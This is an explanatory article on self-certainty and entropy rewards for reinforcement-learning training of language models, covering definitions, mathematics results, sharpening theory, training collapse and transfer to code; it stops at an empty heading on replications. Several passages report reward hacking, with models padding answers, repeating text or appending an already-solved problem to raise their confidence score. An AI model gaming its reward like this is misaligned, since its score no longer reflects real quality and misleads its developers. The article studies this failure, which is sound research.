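# Self-certainty and entropy rewards beyond mathematics: code, medicine, instruction following and writing

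## What are self-certainty and entropy rewards, and what did they achieve in mathematics?

Self-certainty and entropy rewards are signals for training large language models by reinforcement learning. Both are calculated from the model's own output probabilities, and a response earns a higher reward when the model generated it with more confidence, whether or not it is right. In 2025 several research groups reported that these rewards improved models' performance in mathematics, in some cases about as much as training with an answer key. The result drew attention because the need for answer keys limits what models can be trained on. Competition problems come with them, but a good test suite for a program takes work to write, and an essay has no key. A reward that needs no key could in principle be used for all of these tasks, but most of the early experiments measured mathematics.

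"Confidence reward" is a convenient name for the whole family, that is, for any training reward that depends only on the model's output probabilities.

### Reinforcement learning on sampled responses

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, known as the next-token distribution. The software draws a token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. The same problem can therefore yield a different response each time.

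Reinforcement learning uses that variety. For each training problem, the model generates several complete responses, a reward function scores each one, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the stored one, or if a program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Developers used this method to train DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models of 2025.

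Most of the experiments on confidence rewards use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others to the same problem. If a group of n responses receives the rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the response, and a negative one lowers it. Suppose that one response in a group of four is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Papers in this field also use "GRPO" as the name of a baseline, and there it means GRPO with correctness rewards.

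Two devices keep the model from changing too fast. GRPO clips each update, so that the optimizer gains nothing by moving a token's probability beyond a set ratio. Many recipes also subtract a KL penalty from the reward:

objective = expected reward − β · KL(current model ‖ starting model)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions q and p, it equals Σ q log(q/p), which is zero only when the two are identical. A larger coefficient β on the KL penalty keeps the model closer to its starting distribution.

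In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) replaced GRPO's correctness reward rᵢ with a score for the model's confidence in response i and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. They named their method Intuitor and the general approach reinforcement learning from internal feedback (RLIF).

This small substitution changes which problems the model learns from. Under RLVR, if the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, their rewards are identical, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Confidence scores almost never tie, so almost every group updates the model, including groups with no correct response. And because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, slight differences in confidence produce advantages as large as those from big differences.

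### The four rewards

T is the number of tokens in a response, yₜ is the token at step t, pₜ is the next-token distribution from which yₜ was drawn, and |V| is the vocabulary size. Logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) express four confidence rewards in the same form, as a measure of confidence at each token averaged over the response.

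**Self-certainty** is the average KL divergence from the uniform distribution U to the model's next-token distribution:

self-certainty = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ)

The uniform distribution gives every token the same probability, 1/|V|, and stands for complete uncertainty. Writing out the divergence for a single step shows what the measure responds to:

KL(U ‖ p) = Σᵥ (1/|V|) · log[(1/|V|) / p(v)]

= Σᵥ (1/|V|) · [−log|V| − log p(v)]

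= −log|V| − (1/|V|) Σᵥ log p(v)

The first term is a constant, and it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. What remains is the average of −log p(v) over the whole vocabulary, with every token counting equally however improbable it is. (Jin and colleagues print the last line with both signs reversed. That is a slip, since the quantity would then fall as confidence rose.)

**The token entropy reward** is the negative of the average Shannon entropy:

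token entropy reward = −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ), where H(p) = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log|V|, when the distribution is uniform. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with negative entropy as the reward in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* and named the method RENT. Because KL(p ‖ U) = log|V| − H(p), minimizing entropy maximizes the same divergence as self-certainty, but with the two arguments swapped. The swap matters because entropy weights each token's logarithm by the token's own probability, so very improbable tokens hardly count.

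**The trajectory entropy reward** ignores the rest of the distribution and uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually produced:

trajectory entropy reward = (1/T) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ)

This reward is the log-probability of the whole response divided by its length. At each step, the expected value of log pₜ(yₜ) is −H(pₜ), so the reward is a noisy estimate of the token entropy reward, based on one sampled token per step. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both entropy rewards, under the name EM-RL, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. They summed over the tokens of a response instead of averaging. Each term in either sum is zero or negative, so extra tokens can lower the total but never raise it, which puts long responses at a disadvantage.

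**Probability disparity** is the average gap between the most likely and the second most likely token:

probability disparity = (1/T) Σₜ [pₜ(most likely token) − pₜ(second most likely token)]

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists a variant that scores only the tokens of the final answer, not the reasoning before it.

These definitions can give different answers about which of two predictions is more confident, even though they sound nearly the same. Two possible distributions over a vocabulary of four tokens show how.

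| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.9, 0.0333, 0.0333, 0.0333 |
| Entropy (lower is more confident) | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Self-certainty (higher is more confident) | 2.42 | 1.19 |
| Probability disparity (higher is more confident) | 0.002 | 0.867 |

For A, the four logarithms are −0.693, −0.697, −6.908 and −6.908. Their average is −3.801, and subtracting log 4 = 1.386 from 3.801 gives a self-certainty of about 2.42. For B, the average logarithm is −2.577, which gives 1.19. By entropy and by probability disparity, B is the more confident prediction, as most people would expect, because A is close to a coin toss between two tokens. But A's self-certainty is about twice B's. Nearly all of A's score comes from the two tokens at 0.001, because self-certainty rises as the probabilities of unlikely tokens approach zero, and A gives two tokens much lower probabilities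 than B gives any.

The effect is stronger with a real vocabulary. Qwen2.5, the family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba used in most of these experiments, has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, and the token the model produces is just one of those averaged in self-certainty. The token entropy reward also cannot exceed zero, whereas self-certainty has no upper limit, because −log p(v) grows without bound as any probability shrinks toward zero.

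Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) introduced self-certainty in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* as a way to pick the best of many sampled responses, before anyone trained on it. They sampled 64 responses per question from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on fairly hard problems from the MATH dataset. Correct responses had higher self-certainty on average than wrong ones. A score equivalent to the average log-probability did not separate the two groups clearly and favoured responses that contained no answer. These results were the main empirical reason to think that self-certainty might serve as a reward.

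Majority voting, the other common reward that needs no labels, treats the most frequent final answer among many responses as correct and rewards the responses that reach it. It requires answers that a program can extract and compare, such as numbers, so it does not work for code or essays, where two good responses rarely match. On mathematics with clear final answers, however, Kang and colleagues found that majority voting was more accurate than picking the single most self-certain response from the same number of responses.

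### The results in mathematics

Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty as the reward to train Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Qwen2.5-3B is a base model, which has only been pretrained, whereas an instruct model has also been trained to follow instructions. Each update covered 128 problems with seven responses to each, and the KL coefficient was 0.005. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems from the same collection, rose from 0.544 to 0.612, while GRPO, which rewarded correct answers, reached 0.636 under identical settings. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 0.673 to 0.792, against 0.826 for GRPO. Self-certainty thus delivered about three quarters of GRPO's gain, which the paper describes as matching GRPO. Majority voting came closer, with 0.636 on MATH500 and 0.820 on GSM8K.

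The gap between self-certainty and GRPO closed with larger models. Both rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 0.636 to 0.750, and Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.770 with self-certainty and 0.758 with GRPO. The original recipe failed on these larger models from the start, so Zhao and colleagues simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled 16 responses per problem. The strength of the KL penalty had little effect on mathematics performance. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH500 stayed between 0.598 and 0.618 for every value tested from zero to 0.01.

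The gains from self-certainty in mathematics came almost at once. After ten updates, Qwen2.5-3B trained with self-certainty scored 0.618 on MATH500 and 0.811 on GSM8K, slightly above its final scores and well ahead of GRPO at the same point (0.596 and 0.758). This fits the wider pattern He and colleagues found in 2026, in which accuracy under confidence rewards first rises and later falls.

Agarwal and colleagues used entropy rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra pretraining on mathematics, on about 35,000 problems without their answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.9% to 42.9% with the token entropy reward and to 41.6% with the trajectory entropy reward. GRPO with correct answers reached 42.1%, and RLOO, a related algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others, reached 43.9%. Results varied by benchmark, with token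 entropy well ahead of GRPO on Minerva Math (30.9% to 25.0%) and slightly behind on AIME 2024, a contest for strong high-school students, where the difference amounts to less than one problem. The group stopped each reinforcement-learning run early based on a validation set. If they measured accuracy there, correct answers influenced when training stopped, which weakens the claim to use no labels.

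In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) minimized the average token entropy directly by gradient descent instead of using reinforcement learning. They trained for ten steps on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 53.0% to 78.8% on MATH500 and from 44.1% to 70.3% on a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC).

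There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. Gao and colleagues chose a problem that the model solved on some attempts but not others, and identifying such a problem requires a reference answer. They also reported peak performance and acknowledged that the method is unstable, with average scores differing by as much as a factor of two across 16 random seeds with the same settings. After about the tenth step, entropy kept falling but accuracy declined. Still, ten steps on one problem can hardly have taught the model any mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from abilities it already had.

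The table gives MATH500 accuracy in percent for the four methods.

| Method | Starting model | Before | After | With correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitor (self-certainty) | Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| RENT (token entropy) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.2 | 82.3 | – |
| EM-RL (token entropy) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.8 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
| One-shot entropy minimization | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.0 | 78.8 | 78.6 |

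The last entry in the right-hand column comes from a model that another group trained with RLVR, so it is a less direct comparison than the GRPO figures above it.

The size of a reported gain depends on the score measured before training, and that score can vary widely for the same model. Two groups tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same benchmark before any training and obtained scores nine points apart. Differences in the prompt, the sampling settings and the program that extracts the answer cause such gaps, and a low starting score makes any method look better. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, three of them on confidence rewards. In most of the seven, they could not tell how large the improvement was because the starting scores were well below the official ones for the same models. In an extreme case from the Intuitor experiments,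 Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.002 to 0.711 on GSM8K. Before training, the model had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive gibberish, so much of the gain must have come from learning to produce a readable answer.

RENT offers the best check on whether these gains come only from better formatting, because Prabhudesai and colleagues started from instruct models and also trained them with a reward for correct formatting alone. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, formatting accounted for 1.2 of the 6.1 points gained on MATH500. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 0.110 to 0.156 with the format reward and to 0.270 with the entropy reward, so the entropy reward did more than improve formatting. They also tested a random reward of 0 or 1 for each response, which produced almost the same scores as the format reward (0.774 on MATH500 and 0.156 on AIME in both cases). Nearly any reward seems to improve this model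 somewhat, and the confidence signal adds to that gain.

On every benchmark except GSM8K, Prabhudesai and colleagues used RENT to train the model on the same problems they tested it on, without the answers. This is a legitimate way to improve a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, but it does not measure improvement on new ones. GSM8K has separate training and test problems, and the results there were mixed. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved from 0.381 to 0.492, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already at 0.906, moved to 0.911.

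### Transfer from mathematics and training on the task itself

There are two separate questions about whether such gains extend beyond mathematics, and they call for different experiments. To test cross-domain transfer, researchers train a model on one kind of task and test it on another. With in-domain training, they train and test it on the same kind of task.

The best-known result of Zhao and colleagues outside mathematics, a gain in coding after training on MATH, is a case of transfer. The reward scored only solutions to mathematics problems, not programs. The coding gain could come from better-formed output or from a habit of reasoning before answering, so it leaves open whether the programs that the model generates most confidently are the correct ones. Training directly on code depends on this, because the reward then ranks programs by the model's confidence in them. If the confident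 programs tend to be wrong, training makes wrong programs more probable.

A model could therefore do well in one kind of experiment and badly in the other. Training on programming can also improve mathematics. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for 50 updates on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, its accuracy rose from 0.544 to 0.572 on MATH500 and from 0.673 to 0.743 on GSM8K. Both gains were smaller than those from training on MATH. In a later study, Jin and colleagues trained models on programming problems alone, then tested them on both new programming problems and AIME.

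## Why does rewarding confidence help at first, and why can it then do harm?

A confidence reward can only move probability toward outputs that the starting model already favoured, which researchers call sharpening. The reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so its effect on accuracy depends on how often the favoured outputs are right.

### The arithmetic of sharpening

Suppose that the reward r(y) for each response y stays fixed during training, and that the optimizer maximizes the expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. If p is the starting model's distribution over responses and q is the trained model's, the objective is

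Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)]

= −β Σ q(y) log[q(y) / (p(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

Apart from a constant, the second line is −β times the KL divergence between q and the distribution proportional to p(y) · exp(r(y)/β). The divergence is smallest when the two are identical, so the best q is

q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

If the reward is the response's log-probability under the starting model, r(y) = log p(y), the exponential equals p(y)^(1/β) and the optimum is

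q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + 1/β)

For β = 0.5 the exponent is 3. The table applies it to a problem with three possible answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cubed | 0.216 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| After training (cubes divided by their sum, 0.244) | 0.885 | 0.111 | 0.004 |

If A is correct, accuracy rises from 60% to 88.5%. If B is correct, it falls from 30% to 11.1%. The ranking of the answers by probability never changes, so a user who always took the top answer would notice no difference.

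In most experiments, however, the training software recomputes the reward from the updated model. Suppose the optimizer repeatedly solves the problem above, recomputing log p(y) from each result while the KL penalty stays tied to the starting model. Each new exponent is then the previous exponent divided by β, plus 1. With β = 0.5, the exponents are 3, 7 and 15, and the probability of A rises from 0.885 to 0.992 to 0.99997. With β above 1, the exponent settles at β/(β − 1), so the less likely answers keep some probability. With β at or below 1, the exponent keeps growing and the probability of A approaches 1.

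### A theorem for majority voting

He and colleagues proved that majority voting leads to the same endpoint under certain assumptions. Let p now stand for the total probability of all responses that end in the most frequent answer, which earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. An optimizer that ran to completion on this fixed reward would raise p to

p* = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 0.5, this takes p from 0.6 to 0.917. A single training update covers only part of that distance. The theorem assumes that the most frequent answer stays the same throughout training and that every update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to p*. Under these assumptions, p converges to 1 geometrically. In the limit, every response with a different answer has probability zero, even if the most frequent answer is wrong. The theorem states that each iteration multiplies the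 remaining gap by e^(−1/β), but the proof obtains this rate only for updates that reach p*.

These assumptions come close to assuming the conclusion, so confidence in the theorem's result depends on the evidence for them. He et al. tested them on four MATH500 problems, training on one problem at a time with 1,024 responses per update. The leading answer started with between 7% and 15% of the probability, gained at each of the first ten updates, and had between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50. No other answer overtook it on any of the four problems.

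Their ordinary training runs use eight responses, not 1,024. An answer with a probability of 12% turns up about once in eight responses, so another answer will often be the most frequent in such a small sample. The assumption of a stable majority is therefore weakest on problems where the model is least sure.

The theorem does not cover confidence rewards, but He et al. extend it to some of them with a proof sketch, which requires that a more probable response always earns a higher reward. The raw probability of a response meets this condition by definition. The sketch also includes the trajectory entropy reward, which does not always meet it. A ten-token response with a total log-probability of −5 is far more probable than a 100-token response with a total of −20, but their averages per token are −0.5 and −0.2, so the less probable response earns more. He et al. leave self-certainty out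 of the sketch because even a very improbable response can have high self-certainty, and they argue only informally that this reward also leads to sharpening.

Another of their results does not fit the theorem. They trained two models by majority voting on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, then tested them on the same problems. If the models had only converged on their initial majority answer to each problem, their accuracy after training would have been about that of their initial majority votes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 1,024 responses was right on 50.8% of the problems before training, but its average accuracy after training was 68.1%. For the 1.5B version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. Training must have changed the majority answer from wrong to right on some problems, so it did more than sharpen the models' answers to each problem separately.

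### Early gains and later collapse

To see how long the gains last, He and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. At first, training with rewards from majority voting matched or beat training with correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model increasingly gave the same wrong answer across its attempts at a problem.

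The group then varied four settings to test whether poor tuning caused the collapse. When each batch of 64 problems was split into 64 updates, most updates used rewards from an older version of the model, and majority voting collapsed within 20 steps. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per problem and within 220 with 16, but runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. A KL penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

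He and colleagues also compared majority voting with four confidence rewards, and the failures looked quite different:

- Self-certainty and majority voting declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass.
- The probability of the whole response, a product of token probabilities, led to very short answers.
- Both entropy rewards led to repetitive text.

The paper concludes that collapse is inevitable for all such rewards, but in its own experiments self-certainty with a KL penalty did not collapse, though it also improved little. Most of these runs used the same small model, and all used mathematics problems. The time to collapse varies so much between starting models that He and colleagues propose using it to measure how suitable a model is for reinforcement learning.

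Results on individual problems support the idea of sharpening. The group picked 25 MATH500 problems at random and trained the model on each one separately for 100 epochs, using the trajectory entropy reward. On 22 of them, the model's most probable response stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. On two problems a wrong answer became right, and on one a right answer became wrong. The outcome depended largely on whether the most confident of the eight sampled responses was usually correct. When it was, training could turn a wrong answer into a right one.

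In a follow-up, training on any one of six problems where the model's most confident response was usually wrong still corrected its answers to two other problems. The same two problems had gone from wrong to right in the earlier experiment, so the model was evidently already close to solving them, which weakens the evidence for generalization.

### Why small training sets are safer

Sharpening each problem separately cannot explain a complete collapse. If the model converged on its most probable answer to every problem, its accuracy would settle at the share of problems for which that answer is correct. But when He and colleagues made 1,024 updates using rewards from a single round of responses to 1,024 problems, accuracy fell to zero on all three test sets.

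Whether training collapsed depended on the number of training problems. The group trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority voting on random subsets of DAPO-17k, with 32 problems per batch and 600 steps in each run. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Repeating the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems under three random seeds gave the same pattern. The model did not collapse after seeing each of 32 problems 600 times, but it did collapse with 16,384 problems, even though it saw each only about once.

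He and colleagues suggest that a model can fit a few problems through small, local changes to its weights, while a large set forces it to change its general behaviour. In support, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was stable too, and it also improved accuracy on AIME 2024.

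One experiment used 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers during training was correct, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. The improvement can hardly have come from the content of the rewarded answers, so it must have another source, perhaps a more consistent format or style of working.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) gives a more detailed explanation, which treats collapse as an effect of the weights that all problems share. In the simplest version, each problem has two possible answers. The model's preference between them is the sum of a part specific to the problem and a part common to all problems, such as a general bias toward a certain number. Every problem's reward affects the common part, but each specific part receives only its own problem's share of the training.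 With more problems, individual preferences therefore take longer to become firm, while the common bias can grow as fast as before. If the bias grows large enough before those preferences are firm, the model gives every problem the same answer.

The common bias grows only while the model is undecided. With three sampled responses per problem, this means that the leading answer has a probability below about 79%. Collapse sets in above a critical number of problems,

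N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)])

where δ is the size of the initial random bias and λ is the strength of the coupling between problems. F(a) is the speed at which a single problem sharpens from its starting confidence a, and F* is that speed at the 79% threshold. For three responses, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the leading answer's probability. Raising the starting p from 0.6 to 0.7 makes the critical number about five times as large, and a model that starts above the threshold never collapses in this theory.

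Simulations agreed with these predictions. In a small Transformer, the type of neural network used for language models, Ding prevented collapse by removing the common direction and caused it again by restoring that direction. But forecasts for individual runs did no better than a rule that always predicted collapse. The theory is about majority voting, so its application to self-certainty and entropy is still a conjecture.

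### Raising the reward without better answers

A model trained on a confidence reward can also increase its score by changing the form of its responses, most simply their length. Suppose a 100-token response has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, or −50 in total. If the model then repeats itself for another 100 tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.01, the total falls to −51 but the average rises to −0.255. A reward based on the total therefore favours stopping early, while one based on the average favours padding the response with predictable text.

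When Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B with the summed log-probability, its response length and accuracy dropped sharply. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B with the average log-probability, its responses grew longer and longer, and training became unstable. Averaging therefore replaces a bias toward short responses with a bias toward long ones.

Repetition is an especially effective way to pad a response, because once a model is in a loop, the next token is almost certain and its entropy is close to zero. After a few updates with the token entropy reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was already prone to repetition, gave the same character in response to every prompt. The formula that Zhao and colleagues print for this reward has the wrong sign, but minimizing entropy would make a model converge on one character. They also found that incomplete or confusing training questions can push a model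 toward repetition when the reward is self-certainty.

Low entropy throughout a response may be a poor target for reasoning even when the response doesn't become repetitive. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETR* that high-entropy steps often contain self-checking, marked by words such as "wait" and "but", and argue that minimizing overall entropy may discourage it. Their reward favours entropy that falls over the course of a solution, and applies only if the final answer is correct.

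GRPO makes these problems worse by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Four responses with average log-probabilities of −0.300, −0.301, −0.302 and −0.303 get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as if they had scored −0.3, −0.6, −0.9 and −1.2. Xiong and colleagues explain that the division is meant to make questions with different reward scales comparable. Under correctness rewards or majority voting, training on a problem stops once all the responses agree, but with confidence scores the optimizer keeps making full-size updates when the remaining differences are little more than noise.

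GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, σ, also weakens the KL penalty. Maximizing r/σ − β · KL is equivalent to maximizing r − βσ · KL, so the effective penalty coefficient is only βσ. For the average log-probability of a response with T tokens, He and colleagues derive an exponent of 1 + 1/(βT) in place of 1 + 1/β. With β = 0.005 and T = 500, this is 1.4, which is mild sharpening. Dividing the same reward by a standard deviation of 0.02 raises the exponent to 21. This may partly explain why the KL penalty did so little in their experiments. Their own explanation is that a penalty designed for fixed rewards cannot stabilize training when the reward changes along with the model.

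### Does recomputing the reward prevent exploitation?

Zhao and colleagues claim nearly the opposite for self-certainty, that recomputing the reward from the current model keeps training stable. They compared this online reward with an offline one, in which a frozen copy of the starting model scored the responses. At around the 100th update, the model trained with the offline reward learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its self-certainty score, but its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. The model trained with the online reward showed no such behaviour.

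This does not contradict the sharpening calculation, which concerns how far probability concentrates, not how a model might pad its responses. Something very similar happened with the online reward when the group first trained Qwen2.5-7B. After solving the given problem, the model went on to an unrelated one, more often as training progressed. The current model would presumably also be confident about an easy problem that it had added itself. Recomputing the reward may help, but it was not enough for this model, whose training became stable only after the group revised the recipe.

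Zhao and colleagues also compared self-certainty with the token entropy reward by training Qwen2.5-3B for two epochs under identical settings. Accuracy peaked at a similar level with both rewards. It then stayed near that peak with self-certainty but declined steadily with the entropy reward, which also led to longer responses. He and colleagues independently found that self-certainty was among the slowest rewards to degrade, so the ranking seems fairly reliable.

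How long self-certainty remains stable is less clear. Two epochs on MATH at 128 problems per update is only about 117 updates, whereas the most stable runs of He and colleagues lasted around 1,000 steps before collapsing. The algorithm also matters. When Zhao and colleagues optimized self-certainty directly as a loss function, without GRPO, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed.

There is some evidence that the reward was still informative after ordinary training. On MATH500, self-certainty separated correct from incorrect responses better in the trained model than in a model trained with correctness rewards. A reward that still tracks correctness can keep helping, at least on problems of this kind.

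### What the theory predicts for other tasks

If sharpening runs to completion and affects each problem separately, accuracy ends up equal to the share of problems on which the model's most probable answer is correct. Suppose a model gives its top three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on every problem, and the correct answer is always one of the first two. If the first answer is correct on 70% of problems, sharpening raises accuracy from 51% to 70%. If it is correct on only 30%, sharpening lowers accuracy from 39% to 30%. The break-even point is about 43%. On factual or medical questions, sharpening should therefore help where the model usually favours the right answer and do harm where it has learned a common misconception.

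Confidence rewards can also do harm on tasks with many correct outputs, because most of them score each response separately and don't group equivalent responses together. If a model generates five different correct programs with a probability of 0.12 each and one faulty program with a probability of 0.4, it is right 60% of the time. Sharpening this distribution with an exponent of 3 raises the faulty program's probability to 88% and reduces accuracy to 12%. Something similar can happen in mathematics when there are many ways to reach the right answer, but there majority voting can pool all the responses with the same result.

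A story or an essay has no correct answer, and the theory makes no prediction about its quality. It does predict a loss of variety, because repeated sharpening eventually leaves a single response to each prompt, even if many others were just as good. Readers would prefer the result only if the most probable text were also the best. If Ding's theory carries over to confidence rewards, open-ended writing should also be especially vulnerable to collapse across prompts. A bias shared across prompts grows when the model is undecided, and in open-ended writing the model typically spreads its probability over many possible texts. The bias might be a stock opening or a fixed format that appears in every response.

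## Does training on mathematics make a model better at code?

Training on mathematics usually makes a model better at code, but the size of the gain varies widely between models and between research groups. Much of the gain seems to come from learning to answer in the format the tests require rather than learning to program. The best-known evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who trained models on MATH with self-certainty as the reward and then tested them on two programming benchmarks.

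### The two benchmarks

Jain, Han and colleagues built *LiveCodeBench* (2024) from problems on the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The model writes a Python program for each problem, and the grading software runs it on test inputs. The v6 release, which Zhao and colleagues used, has 1,055 problems published between May 2023 and April 2025.

Gu, Rozière and colleagues designed *CRUXEval* (2024) to test whether a model can follow existing code. In its CRUXEval-O part, the model gets a short Python function and an input, and must state what the function returns. CRUXEval-O has 800 problems, and a model can do well on them without writing code.

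Given these sizes, the choice of problems alone gives LiveCodeBench scores of 10 to 15% a standard error of about one percentage point, so a difference of less than about three points between two models is weak evidence of a real difference. On CRUXEval-O, the threshold is closer to five points. *LiveCodeBench* repeatedly drew 349 problems from an early set of 511 and estimated the variation in scores at 1 to 1.5%. Chance differences between training runs add further noise, which only repeated runs could measure.

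A model may also have seen some of the problems during pretraining. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, treats LiveCodeBench v6 as useful only for comparison with earlier work. A model with training data from after April 2025 could have seen any of the benchmark's problems. Such exposure matters less when comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, because a model that knew a solution afterward probably knew it before. But reinforcement learning could make the model more likely to reproduce a memorized solution.

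### Results across seven models

Training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with self-certainty raised its LiveCodeBench score from 9.3% to 15.3%, or from about 98 solved problems to about 161. The model scored 8.5% after training on the same problems with GRPO, and 8.6% with majority voting. On CRUXEval-O, self-certainty raised the score from 23.6% to 41.6%, compared with 34.1% for GRPO and 29.9% for majority voting. Both leads over GRPO are too large to be explained by the choice of problems.

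The table gives the results for all seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested, in percent.

| Starting model | LiveCodeBench before | Self-certainty | GRPO | CRUXEval-O before | Self-certainty | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 | 23.6 | 41.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 19.0 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 |
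| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.0 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 49.1 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.8 | 35.6 | – | 66.3 | 67.7 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10.6 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 26.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 23.8 | 21.5 | 21.8 |

All four Qwen2.5 models improved on both benchmarks. Results on fewer models support the claim that self-certainty transfers to code better than correctness rewards do. On LiveCodeBench, self-certainty was ahead only on the two smallest models, and the two rewards were about level on Llama and on every larger model with a GRPO run. On CRUXEval-O, self-certainty was ahead on four of the six models with a GRPO run, but only its lead on Qwen2.5-3B is clearly larger than the noise.

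Outside the Qwen2.5 family there was little transfer. Qwen3-14B did not improve on LiveCodeBench, and Llama's gain of 2.8 points is about the smallest that the benchmark can detect. Zhao and colleagues included OLMo-2, the only one of the models with public training data, partly to address the concern that pretraining data might contain test problems. Its MATH500 score rose from 30.2% to 37.2%, but its code results provide no evidence of transfer. It solved only about five more LiveCodeBench problems than before, and its CRUXEval-O score fell slightly.

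### How much the result depends on the KL penalty

The headline gain on LiveCodeBench is fragile. Zhao and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5-3B experiment with different strengths of KL penalty:

| KL coefficient β | LiveCodeBench (%) | CRUXEval-O (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| 0 | 8.1 | 39.0 |
| 0.0001 | 9.0 | 36.4 |
| 0.005 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| 0.01 | 13.0 | 39.4 |

With no penalty, the model ended slightly below its starting score on LiveCodeBench, and a very weak penalty did no better. On CRUXEval-O, every setting ended well above the starting score and above GRPO's 34.1%. Accuracy in mathematics was nearly the same at every setting. The penalty specifically protected the model's ability to write a program when asked for one.

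Zhao and colleagues explain that self-certainty gives the model no outside feedback on its responses, so the penalty has to keep it from drifting into degenerate behaviour. The drift may not hurt performance on mathematics problems, because the model keeps practising them during training. Training on MATH never involves writing a program, so a model could lose the habit of writing code without any effect on its reward. But the paper gives only one score for each setting, so part of the difference could be chance.

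The paper's main text gives the coefficient for the 3B run as 0.005, but its hyperparameter table gives 0.0005. The discrepancy would not matter for most benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, however, 0.0005 lies between a setting with no gain and one with the full gain, so a group that followed the table might not reproduce the result.

### Replications by other groups

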